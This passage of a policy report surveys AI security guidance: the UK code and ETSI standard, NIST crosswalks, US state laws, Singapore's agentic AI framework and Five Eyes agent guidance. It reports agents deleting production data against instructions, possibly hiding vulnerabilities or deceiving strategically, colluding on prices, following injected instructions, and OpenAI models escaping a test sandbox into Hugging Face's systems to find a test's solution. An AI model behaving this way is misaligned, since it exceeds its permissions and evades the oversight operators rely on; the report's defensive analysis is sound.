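In June 2024, Australia's agency published translations of NCSC's guidelines in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, and in simplified Chinese. Neither Papua New Guinea nor China had signed the guidelines, and the translations don't show whether their governments were interested. In Poland, the research institute NASK hosts slides on the later British code, NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, which counts as a mention at most. For Chile, Nigeria and Israel, among others, there is no sign of national rules or guidance built on the four parts. Some may exist in local languages, but a ministry that had made the guidelines compulsory would probably have said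 so.

### From a British code to a European standard

The UK went furthest. In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over digital policy from DCMS, published a draft code of practice in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT said it had based the draft on the joint guidelines, and eight of the draft's 12 principles have exactly the same titles as headings in the guidelines.

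DSIT's main addition in the code was to assign each action to developers, to the operators who put a system to use, or to the people who control its data. The guidelines address only an unspecified "you". The code also follows the convention in technical standards of using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Because the code is voluntary, its requirements bind only organisations that want to say they follow it.

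DSIT had some evidence of a need for guidance. It commissioned a survey of 350 British businesses that used AI or were considering it, and 47% had no security practices specific to AI. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that its consultation drew 123 responses, and that 80% of those who answered the main question supported a code followed by a global standard. The respondents were self-selected, and their support doesn't show how many companies would follow the code.

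The final version, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), came out on 31 January. DSIT had added a 13th principle, on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. It then took the code to ETSI, the standards body that had turned the British device code into a European standard. DSIT said it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast.

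ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification on 23 April, less than three months after the AI code was published, and adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. The AI code took just over ten months to become a European standard, compared with about 20 months for the device code.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reproduces most of the British code with light edits, which helps explain how quickly it followed. One definition still contains the phrase "the voluntary Code has placed expectations on Developers", although the document is now an ETSI standard rather than a UK code. ETSI did add notes linking the code's roles to those in the EU's AI Act. In DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the British government promised to update its own documents to match ETSI's.

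European standards also lead almost automatically to national adoption, because national standards bodies have to publish or endorse them. ETSI set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for this one. Estonia, which signed the 2023 guidelines, made ETSI's standard a national one from 31 December 2025. Slovenia, which did not sign, published its version six days later. Signing made no visible difference here. Membership of the European standards system mattered instead, which would explain why a small country with no part in the guidelines ended up with much of their content.

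Adopting EN 304 223 as a national standard does not require anyone to follow it. Estonia's catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations linked to the standard, so a company that meets it gets no presumption of conformity. A minority of respondents wanted DSIT to make the requirements compulsory, and DSIT considered this but decided to concentrate on the standard.

The biggest difference from smart devices is that no government appears to have put the AI standard into law or a labelling scheme, as several did with parts of the device standard. Doing so would also be harder. The AI standard has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a "shall" and 23 only a "should", and few are as easy to check as the device standard's rule on default passwords. ETSI has written a companion specification on assessing conformity, so certification is possible, but companies still need a reason to seek it.

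The standard's weakest principle, human responsibility, is also among the most relevant to agents. Only one of its five provisions is a requirement, and it applies only where an organisation already relies on human oversight to control a risk. Designing a system so that people can oversee it is a recommendation. The standard is stricter on access, requiring that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. That rule would apply directly to an agent with access to a company's mailbox and payment system.

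### What companies asked for and what they got

Comparing the draft and final versions of the code could reveal company influence. The best published set of requests is the response by techUK (2024), a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies. Its largest complaint, shared by most members who contributed, was that a new national code was unnecessary and the government should promote existing standards instead. One member doubted that the United States or China would accept a standard from a European body, and reported that most market demand was for NIST's approach. DSIT went ahead with the code despite these objections.

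The members did better on details:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Request in techUK's response | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who control data | Called "data controllers" | Drop a term with another meaning in data protection law | "Data custodians" |
| Checking that security controls are built in | Developers "shall" validate this | Developers "should" verify it | Developers "should" verify it |
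| List of attackers' motives and routes | Required | One member found it burdensome | Moved to a separate guide |
| New model functions | Developers must tell users and let them opt out | One member found it disproportionate | Operators must tell users about security updates |
| Recovery after a failure | Incident plan required | One member wanted a recovery plan too | Both required, with testing |
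| Help for customers after an incident, agreed in contracts | Recommended | One member found it disproportionate | Still recommended |
| AI that strays beyond its intended task | No specific provision | One member wanted it covered | No specific provision |

The table lists only a selection of the more specific requests, so the number that succeeded means little. The most telling case is in the second row, where DSIT changed the verb and weakened "shall" to "should", exactly as techUK had proposed, but rejected techUK's further request to allow equivalent solutions. DSIT's published response describes this change as adding a need to verify and does not mention the weakening.

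Other changes made the rules stricter. DSIT reported that after consultation it raised four provisions from recommendations to requirements and lowered one. Developers must now publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let others check whether anyone has tampered with a model's files. The draft required organisations to review their staff's AI security training material at least every six months, but DSIT changed this to "regularly" in the final text. TechUK did not comment on that principle, so the request for a lighter rule must have come from somebody else.

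That change matters for convergence because two countries could share or differ on a six-month interval, while "regularly" specifies almost nothing to compare. DSIT also cut back its wording on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, partly because there was no agreed international framework for it. These changes make the text easier for other countries to accept, but leave fewer specific requirements for them to agree on.

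Comparisons like this can show that a text moved towards what a company wanted, but not that the company caused the change. DSIT grouped most of the feedback into themes without naming who had said what, and several respondents may have made the same point. Some techUK members also disagreed about the record-keeping rules. One thought them too heavy and others thought them essential, so whatever DSIT did would have matched somebody's request.

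They also miss whatever happened before the draft. There appears to be no public draft of the 2023 guidelines, so readers can't tell what the 11 companies contributed. Citations don't reliably show this either. The British code cites Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Deloitte, among others, under its first principle. ETSI removed Microsoft and Deloitte from the list but kept the principle's five provisions, which suggests that the citations show which documents have similar content more than who shaped the provisions.

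### NIST's AI framework and its crosswalks

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, ten months before the joint guidelines. It is voluntary and much broader, covering safety, privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security. Like the cybersecurity framework, it lists outcomes grouped by function. Its four functions are Govern, which covers who is responsible; Map, which covers what a system is for and whom it could harm; Measure, which covers testing and tracking the risks; and Manage, which covers deciding what to do about them. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which suggests actions for risks such as false answers.

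Other governments could adopt the framework, but more often they have compared it with a document of their own. In October 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between NIST's framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework and software toolkit. In 2024 Japan's AI Safety Institute published two crosswalks between NIST's framework and the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business, the first comparing terms and the second comparing content.

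A crosswalk saves work. A Singaporean bank that has tested a credit-scoring model with AI Verify can look up which of NIST's outcomes it has already addressed and show the result to its American customers. The customers can decide how much weight to give it, because neither crosswalk obliges anyone to accept the other country's test results. NIST also has no certificate for its AI framework that Singapore or Japan could recognise.

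Governments may be willing to publish crosswalks because they keep full control of their own documents when they do. A crosswalk is therefore mainly a sign of good relations.

### Credit in American state law

The strongest incentive to follow NIST's AI framework was going to come from Colorado. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that broke the rules could defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected the problem and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or an equivalent.

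The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law mainly covers transparency and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

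Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed: the duty of reasonable care, annual impact assessments, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defences. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, describes these as important safeguards. GLACIS, which sells AI compliance services, still recommends that companies follow NIST's framework but notes that doing so is no longer a legal defence in Colorado.

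Ohio's defence for companies that follow the cybersecurity framework has lasted longer than Colorado's, probably because people could already sue over data breaches before Ohio passed its law. The defence was therefore useful whatever happened to other rules. Colorado's defence depended on a duty that the same law created, so it had little use once legislators dropped that duty.

Two other state laws appear to remain in force in late 2026. Texas's AI act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Montana's 2025 law requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk-management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or similar standards. Neither legislature has had a regular session since, because both meet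 only in odd-numbered years. The federal government has put pressure on state AI laws since December 2025, but by June 2026 neither Congress nor a court had overridden them, according to GLACIS.

Both laws require less than Colorado's did. Texas mostly forbids building or using AI with the intent to cause particular harms, such as unlawful discrimination, so few ordinary companies will need the defence. Montana's law applies to a small group, who can comply with a policy that takes NIST's framework into account but departs from it.

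## Singapore's framework for AI agents

On 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. "Agentic AI" is the industry's name for systems built from AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry, wrote the framework for organisations that want to use agents, whether they build or buy them. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The claim depends on the word "comprehensive", because Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) had published draft guidance on securing agents three months earlier.

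Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A shop whose agent charges a customer twice would have to correct the error whether or not it had read IMDA's advice. The framework offers nothing like Belgium's presumption of conformity or Ohio's legal defence, so a company that follows all of it could at most use its records to argue that it had been careful.

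### One agent, four parts

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility. IMDA illustrates all four with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant in chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw can compile research, answer customers and debug code, but its makers launched it with few security controls. IMDA drew on experiments by CSA, Microsoft, the ride-hailing company Grab and GovTech, the government's technology agency.

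Suppose a small travel agency wants OpenClaw to answer customers' messages and change their bookings.

1. **Bound the risks.** IMDA advises against using OpenClaw as it stands with sensitive data or financial transactions, so the agency should keep it away from passport scans and card payments, and off employees' main laptops. IMDA also prefers several narrow agents to one all-powerful one. The agency could let one agent look up flight times and another propose changes to bookings.
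2. **Make humans accountable.** The agency decides which actions need a person's approval, depending on how sensitive the data is and how much a mistake would matter. Cancelling a non-refundable ticket would be an obvious candidate. IMDA wants the computer system to enforce the approval where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The booking system should therefore refuse the cancellation until an employee approves it.
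3. **Apply technical controls.** OpenClaw's default settings are permissive, so the agency tightens them, limits who can message the agent and gives it an account of its own. It then tries to make the agent cancel a ticket without approval and checks that it fails. Once the agent is in use, the agency logs its actions and avoids leaving it unsupervised for long.
4. **Enable users' responsibility.** The agency trains its staff in the risks of careless use. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA also advises telling customers that they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if it goes wrong.

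IMDA leaves each organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. One travel agency might require approval for every change and another only for cancellations above $1,000, and both could fairly say they follow the framework.

### What version 1.5 added

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The acknowledgements list 62 organisations outside government, including a few that are not companies, such as Interpol's Singapore office. The new version has the same four parts but is nearly twice as long. Baker McKenzie (2026) singles out its material on systems of several agents, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far.

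IMDA now suggests detecting automation bias by measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. It sets no threshold. A reviewer who approves 300 requests in a row at two seconds each is probably not reading them. But reviewers will also reject few proposals from an agent that makes few mistakes, so a low rejection rate means little on its own.

The section on several agents working together is new. The launch version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), had made only two short points about them: one agent's mistake can spread to others, and agents can compete or coordinate in ways nobody intended. Version 1.5 names more specific failures:

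- In agent sprawl, an organisation creates agents faster than anyone keeps track of them.
- Agents can miscoordinate because they interpret the same request differently.
- Agents with different goals can come into conflict, as when a customer service agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly and another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.
- Agents can collude without any instruction to do so. Pricing agents at rival companies could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones.

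IMDA says researchers are still studying whether the risks of several agents working together differ in kind from those of a single agent. It advises companies to limit the memory agents share and to make them exchange information in fixed formats instead of free text, which makes it harder for unintended instructions to pass between them. It recommends testing agents together as well as separately, for example to see how the others behave after an attacker takes over one of them.

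These measures work inside one organisation, so they would do little about rival companies' pricing agents, which share no memory and need not exchange messages. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore is among the eight government agencies IMDA thanks, which may be why the framework includes this risk.

### What companies supplied and what IMDA decided

Version 1.5 also added 14 case studies besides the OpenClaw example. Most come from companies:

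| Organisation | What its agents do | Main safeguard it describes |
|---|---|---|
| PwC Singapore | Draft research sections of internal reports | Four groups have separate duties, and a specialist approves the text before anyone relies on it |
| Tencent | Write, test and deploy code | Reading a file needs no approval, but changing one does, with fresh approval each session |
| Workday | Help screen job candidates and schedule interviews | Factsheets tell users what an agent cannot do, such as make hiring decisions |
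| Dayos | Handle internal IT requests | Agents resolve 60% of tickets alone, need an engineer's approval for 30% and may not touch the other 10% |
| OCBC (Bank of Singapore) | Draft memos on where a client's wealth came from | Agents start only when a set workflow calls them, and staff make the decisions |
| Google, with three Singaporean agencies | Test software and apply for social assistance through a web browser | Realistic trials, with people reviewing what the agent does |

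The companies in the case studies describe their own systems, and some sell the products they describe. Several give figures for the money or time they saved. Dayos says its agent cut licence costs by $121,000 a year, and Cyber Sierra, which builds compliance agents, says a task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes. None reports how many errors or security incidents it had before and after adding its safeguards, so the case studies show that the measures are practical but give little evidence that they work.

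The most candid findings come from the trial with Google. In a significant number of cases, the agent put unnecessary personal details into applications for social assistance, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. In some tests, malicious instructions caused it to visit arbitrary web addresses.

IMDA doesn't seem to have required the case studies to match its own advice closely. It tells organisations to give agents the least privilege they need, yet Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, describes 26 internal agents set up to access as much information as possible. Dayos counts access requests among the low-risk, fully reversible tickets its agent handles alone, but if the agent grants access by mistake, someone may read the information before a manager withdraws it.

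IMDA chose the framework's four parts before the case studies arrived and kept them afterwards. It also chose to address the organisations that deploy agents, so it asks little directly of the companies that develop the models. Under the framework, deploying companies should use contracts to get security commitments and information from their suppliers. This focus suits Google, Microsoft and Tencent, which all contributed, but there is no sign that they asked for it. A simpler explanation is that far more companies in Singapore use agents than develop the models behind them.

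The two are hard to separate, because IMDA had also taken comments from companies on the first version. IMDA thanks contributors collectively and doesn't say who proposed what. Companies also influenced the text through their publications. IMDA cites PwC on least privilege and the consultancy McKinsey on ways to take a faulty agent offline. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both contributed to the 2023 joint guidelines on AI security, are not listed as contributors, but the reading list includes documents from both.

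Computer Weekly reported that Google's representative at the launch promoted the company's own protocols, standard ways for agents to communicate with one another and make payments. IMDA had named one of them, Agent2Agent, as an example. Version 1.5 adds shopping and payment protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. IMDA advises using standard protocols where they fit and doesn't favour one company's, but a mention in a government document helps a company that wants others to adopt its protocol.

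### The Cyber Security Agency's separate guidance

CSA published its draft on 22 October 2025 as an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, and took comments until the end of December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Agency opened consultation on addendum to guidelines and companion guide*. CSA published the final version on 17 June 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that CSA developed it with industry, the government and international partners, and that its measures are voluntary too.

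The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore and the American security company CrowdStrike sent comments on the agency's advice. In its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), CrowdStrike strongly supported the agency's decision to address the risks of agents specifically. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it also had a commercial reason to welcome the advice.

The two agencies divide the work mainly by audience. IMDA writes for the whole organisation, including the board members who decide what agents may do and the employees who use them. CSA writes for the people who own, build and secure the systems. This division roughly follows the difference between safety and security. IMDA deals with agents that misunderstand their users or treat groups of people unfairly, and with employees who lose skills because agents have taken over their tasks.

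The third part of IMDA's framework, on technical controls, overlaps with CSA's guidance. It gives a sample of the controls and refers readers to CSA for the rest. For example, IMDA recommends threat modelling, or working out how an attacker could compromise a system, and points to CSA's addendum for the method. One technique is taint tracing, which tracks how untrusted data moves through a system. At the travel agency, a customer's message might pass from the agent that reads it to one that summarises it and then to one that changes bookings. Taint tracing would show that untrusted text can reach the booking system, and therefore where to put a check.

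As well as referring to CSA, IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components and its account of the sources of risk partly from CSA's draft. CSA also acknowledges the limits of its advice. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper that CSA wrote with the research organisation FAR.AI and that IMDA also cites, says that conventional controls are necessary but not sufficient for agents, and identifies important unsolved problems.

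### Uptake in Singapore

On 7 October 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its own AI risk guidelines, which apply to all financial institutions and cover agents along with other AI. The first requirements apply from October 2027 and the rest from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines can't have started from IMDA's framework, because MAS released its draft in November 2025, two months before IMDA launched its framework at Davos.

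MAS contributed to IMDA's framework, but *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Benicia Tan, 2026) reports that the agency still plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. MAS seems to think banks need more than IMDA's advice. It is also working with financial institutions and AI companies on a system to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and to keep a record that auditors can inspect.

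GovTech is building a register of the AI agents that government agencies use and the officers responsible for them. This resembles IMDA's advice to track every agent centrally and link each one to an accountable person. But IMDA had adapted some of its material from a GovTech framework on agents, so it is hard to say which agency is following the other.

The framework's status could also change. In October 2026, members of parliament asked how well prepared Singapore was after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. A senior minister of state replied that existing guidelines and regulations applied to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Elysia Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). He added that sector regulators already work with operators of critical services to assess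 which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not". CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) suggests that any new rules would start with high-risk uses.

IMDA has done the most to make the framework usable. On 14 October 2026 it released a starter kit for testing agents, which it had promised at Davos. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The same day, IMDA announced a scheme to accredit AI testing firms (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*). The scheme could benefit firms like Resaro, an AI testing company whose co-chief executive praised the framework at its launch.

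### Uptake abroad

The framework is less than a year old, so foreign governments have had little time to borrow from it, and it is uncertain whether any have. Singapore's officials have mostly described foreign uptake as a plan. Singapore leads the working group on AI governance in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and will chair ASEAN in 2027. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in November 2026 that Singapore would use its year as chair to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents. Lau also named China, the United States and Estonia as countries exploring ways to give agents trusted identities, but there is no suggestion that these parallel efforts follow Singapore's.

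IMDA has promoted the framework's ideas abroad without naming it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted on good practice for AI in finance. In its *Response to Consultation*, IMDA repeated version 1.5's points on agent sprawl and testing almost word for word but did not mention the framework. If the Board used those points, bank regulators in other countries could adopt Singaporean advice without knowing where it came from. However, the response doesn't show that anyone took the advice.

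No foreign government had a visible part in writing the framework. All eight agencies IMDA thanks are Singaporean, whereas Finnish officials helped draft the European standard for smart devices. IMDA mostly cites companies, consultancies and industry groups, and it cites no other government's guidance on agents. If another country's guidance resembles Singapore's, the shared source may well be a document from Microsoft or OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. Companies also give the framework a route abroad, since its contributors include Baker Tilly Malaysia, an accounting firm, and the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank.

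No organisation can yet get a certificate for following the framework, so other governments have nothing to recognise. Other countries agreed to recognise Singapore's label for smart devices partly because it has defined levels and tests. Accredited testers could eventually assess agents in a similar way, but only if IMDA turns advice that organisations "should consider" into requirements that a tester can check.

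### Why Singapore moved first

The government's stated reason for the framework is that companies will use agents more if they trust them. Lau told Parliament that the government wanted people and businesses in Singapore to be able to use agents with confidence. MDDI (2026) hopes that agents will take over repetitive work in areas such as customer service so that employees can do more valuable tasks. It describes Singapore's approach as "practical and balanced", with guardrails that leave room for innovation, and says it wants to build a trustworthy AI ecosystem internationally.

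A sceptic could read the same events as marketing. The minister launched the framework at Davos, in front of business leaders, and called it the first of its kind. Foreign technology companies supplied case studies and favourable quotes. In June 2026, a few weeks after version 1.5 came out, IMDA announced an AI safety partnership with Microsoft, one of the contributors (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026). On this reading, Singapore gains investment and a place in larger countries' discussions by publishing a document that obliges nobody to do anything.

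The sceptic is probably right that Singapore wants both, but that doesn't make the advice insincere. A government interested only in publicity would have had little reason to publish the flaws its own agencies found in Google's agent, or to warn companies off a popular product. CSA had been working on agents before the Davos launch, and the testing kit came out nine months after the launch, to a much smaller audience. Singapore's interests also fit its stated reasons. It is a small country that imports much of its AI, so it benefits from being known as a place where foreign companies can deploy agents safely, and it would lose that reputation quickly if the agents caused a scandal.

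The sceptical reading will be easier to test when safety conflicts with the companies' interests. If the government's review leads to stricter rules for high-risk uses and large technology companies object, the government's response will be better evidence of its priorities than anything in the framework.

It was also easier for Singapore to move quickly than for a larger country. IMDA could gather comments from eight agencies and publish a voluntary text without a vote in parliament or an agreement with regional governments. Publishing early carried little risk, since IMDA called the framework a "living document" from the start and revised it within four months.

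## The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, about three months after Singapore launched its framework, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries published joint guidance on AI agents. They were more cautious than Singapore and advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By the end of August, however, the Australian and British agencies had both issued advice that allowed for riskier uses.

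### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, and it marks each group of practices as mainly relevant to the developers, vendors or operators of agents. It sorts the risks into five kinds and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

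| Kind of risk | What the agencies worry about | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation makes insecure choices when it sets the system up | A customer support agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach accounts and refunds |
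| Behaviour | The agent does something nobody intended, or an attacker tricks it | An agent that installs patches also deletes the firewall logs because an unauthorised employee asks it to |
| Structure | Failures spread through connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents together approve a payment wrongly, and the scattered logs don't show where the mistake began |

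The purchasing example shows how ordinary shortcuts can let an attacker misuse an agent. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can use all of the agent's access. The attacker's payments raise no alarm because the logs show a trusted agent at work. Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority gets a trusted party to act for them.

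The agencies' remedies could stop the attack at several points. Under least privilege, the agent might be able to read contracts but not change them. If the system checked the agent's authority at every request, it might refuse an unusual payment. A person who had to approve large payments might catch one that got past both checks.

Some of the behaviour risks involve no attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent might hide a vulnerability it has found. The guidance therefore covers safety as well as security, although six security agencies wrote it.

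Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes an incident from a few weeks earlier. A company's agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, despite explicit instructions not to guess or run destructive commands. The agencies recommend giving agents a list of things they must not do, along with hard limits that they cannot override. The incident suggests that the limits matter much more than the list.

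The agencies recommend more than 100 practices, arranged under design, development, deployment and operation, almost the same four stages as in the 2023 joint guidelines. They don't rank the practices or attach numbers to them. This is a big change for ASD, whose Essential Eight listed eight defences for organisations to put in place. A small firm has to decide for itself whether to begin by listing the agents it runs or with cryptographic attestation, a way to prove that an agent is running unmodified code, which few small firms could manage.

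### The low-risk limit

The agencies say in their introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

The rest of the document is harder to reconcile with this. In the introduction, the agencies note that agents already support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Organisations that kept to low-risk tasks would rarely need either rule. In the conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that organisations may take on riskier ones later.

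The agencies may have expected many readers to ignore the limit and wanted to give them useful advice anyway. Or the document may combine the views of agencies that disagreed about how strict to be. Either way, two readers could draw different rules from it. A hospital that started with an agent for ordering stationery and then let it update patient records would be breaking the introduction's advice, but it could claim to be following the conclusion's.

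The caution is also meant to be temporary. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They don't say how to tell when that has happened.

### What an agency signs up to

When agencies issue joint guidance, one typically leads the drafting, the others comment, and each one that agrees adds its name and seal. Australia appears to have led this time. ASD is listed first among the authors, the Australian government holds the copyright, and according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*, the NSA "joined" the Australians. But the NSA also released the text as one of its own Cybersecurity Information Sheets. Joint guidance appeals to agencies partly because each signatory can present the document at home as its own.

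Signing commits an agency to very little beyond that. The agencies describe the guidance as general, accept no liability for losses from relying on it, and set no date for revising it. It does not require signatories to write the advice into national rules or to consult each other before publishing something different. Belgium, Ireland and Romania, by contrast, maintain CyberFundamentals together, so they have to agree on each new version.

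The agencies probably didn't contribute equally. The reading list has sections for documents from the Australian, American, British and Canadian agencies, but none for New Zealand's. This is weak evidence, since New Zealand's staff may have worked on the text without having their own documents to list. Still, signing lets a small agency offer its country's companies nearly 30 pages of detailed advice with little work. NCSC NZ presents the text on its own website under the title *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*.

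Although the text is shared, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), dated July, differs slightly from the Australian edition. The Canadian edition advises adopting agents "cautiously", where the Australian one has "with security in mind". The Australian edition defines agents as systems that rely on an AI model, such as a large language model, while the Canadian one requires a large language model, so an agent built on another kind of model fits only the Australian definition. Both editions say they focus mainly on language models, so the difference has little practical effect. The sentence limiting agents to low-risk tasks is the same in both.

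Soon afterwards, the five countries issued another joint text on AI. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, dated 23 June 2026, is a call by the heads of their cybersecurity agencies for action on the cyber risks of the most advanced AI models.

### Companies in the background

The agencies credit no companies as contributors to the guidance on agents, whereas the 2023 joint guidelines list 11. Companies may have been just as involved this time, because agencies can consult them without naming them.

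Industry's ideas still reached the document through its references. The agencies recommend modelling threats using OWASP's lists of risks and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit. OWASP's lists are largely the work of volunteers, many of them employed by technology companies. The agencies consider these sources incomplete, however. They note that OWASP's list for language models and ATLAS concentrate on the models' weaknesses, and that industry reports cover the misuse of AI platforms more than threats specific to agents.

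Two months later, ASD was much more open about its company contacts in an update on harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI model and plans tasks, runs tools, checks results and coordinates several agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses* dates the update to 13 July. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) thanks Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for their consultation, and describes five harnesses, four of which come from the technology companies it thanks.

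This looks like government advertising for the companies, and they surely welcomed it. But ASD's main message does not suit Anthropic and OpenAI, which charge more for their best models. ASD tells organisations that they don't need the best models to defend themselves, because a good harness running mid-tier models can match the results of the most advanced ones. The fifth harness, OpenHack, is free, open-source software from a security firm that ASD does not thank.

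### What the signatories published alone

#### Australia

The July update is hard to reconcile with the low-risk limit. ASD urges organisations to adopt AI-enabled security tools and gives the example of Microsoft's MDASH, a harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to search for vulnerabilities, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them. An organisation could run such a tool on an isolated copy of its code, which would limit the damage from a mistake, but a list of its unrepaired security flaws would still be highly sensitive. ASD acknowledges that criminals can use the same tools to find flaws, and argues that defenders therefore need to adopt them at least as quickly.

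On 24 July ASD responded to an incident at OpenAI. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where AI researchers share models and data. They were looking for the solution to the test.

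The statement by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) is the clearest case of a signatory building on the joint guidance. It repeats much of the guidance, including least privilege, human approval for high-impact actions and detailed logs, and urges organisations to read the full text. It also recommends starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". ASD kept this advice from the conclusion of the joint guidance but dropped the stricter wording of the introduction, less than three months after publishing the guidance.

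The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) later published separate guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk, according to *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. This guidance is closer to the subject of the joint text than the July update, which treated the harness mainly as a tool for defenders.

iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that ASD also urged organisations to use controls in the harness against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page take over an agent. The joint guidance recommends filters that detect such instructions, but claims only that controls on an agent's inputs can partly reduce the risk. If no filter is reliable, an organisation has to limit what a deceived agent can do. The harness is a good place for those limits because it stands between the model and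 its tools. A harness that refuses to send files outside the company will refuse whether or not an attacker has persuaded the model to try.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has since published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, and guidance on securing AI testing environments, the kind of environment from which OpenAI's models escaped. Australia has added more to the joint guidance than any other signatory whose publications are described here.

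#### The United Kingdom

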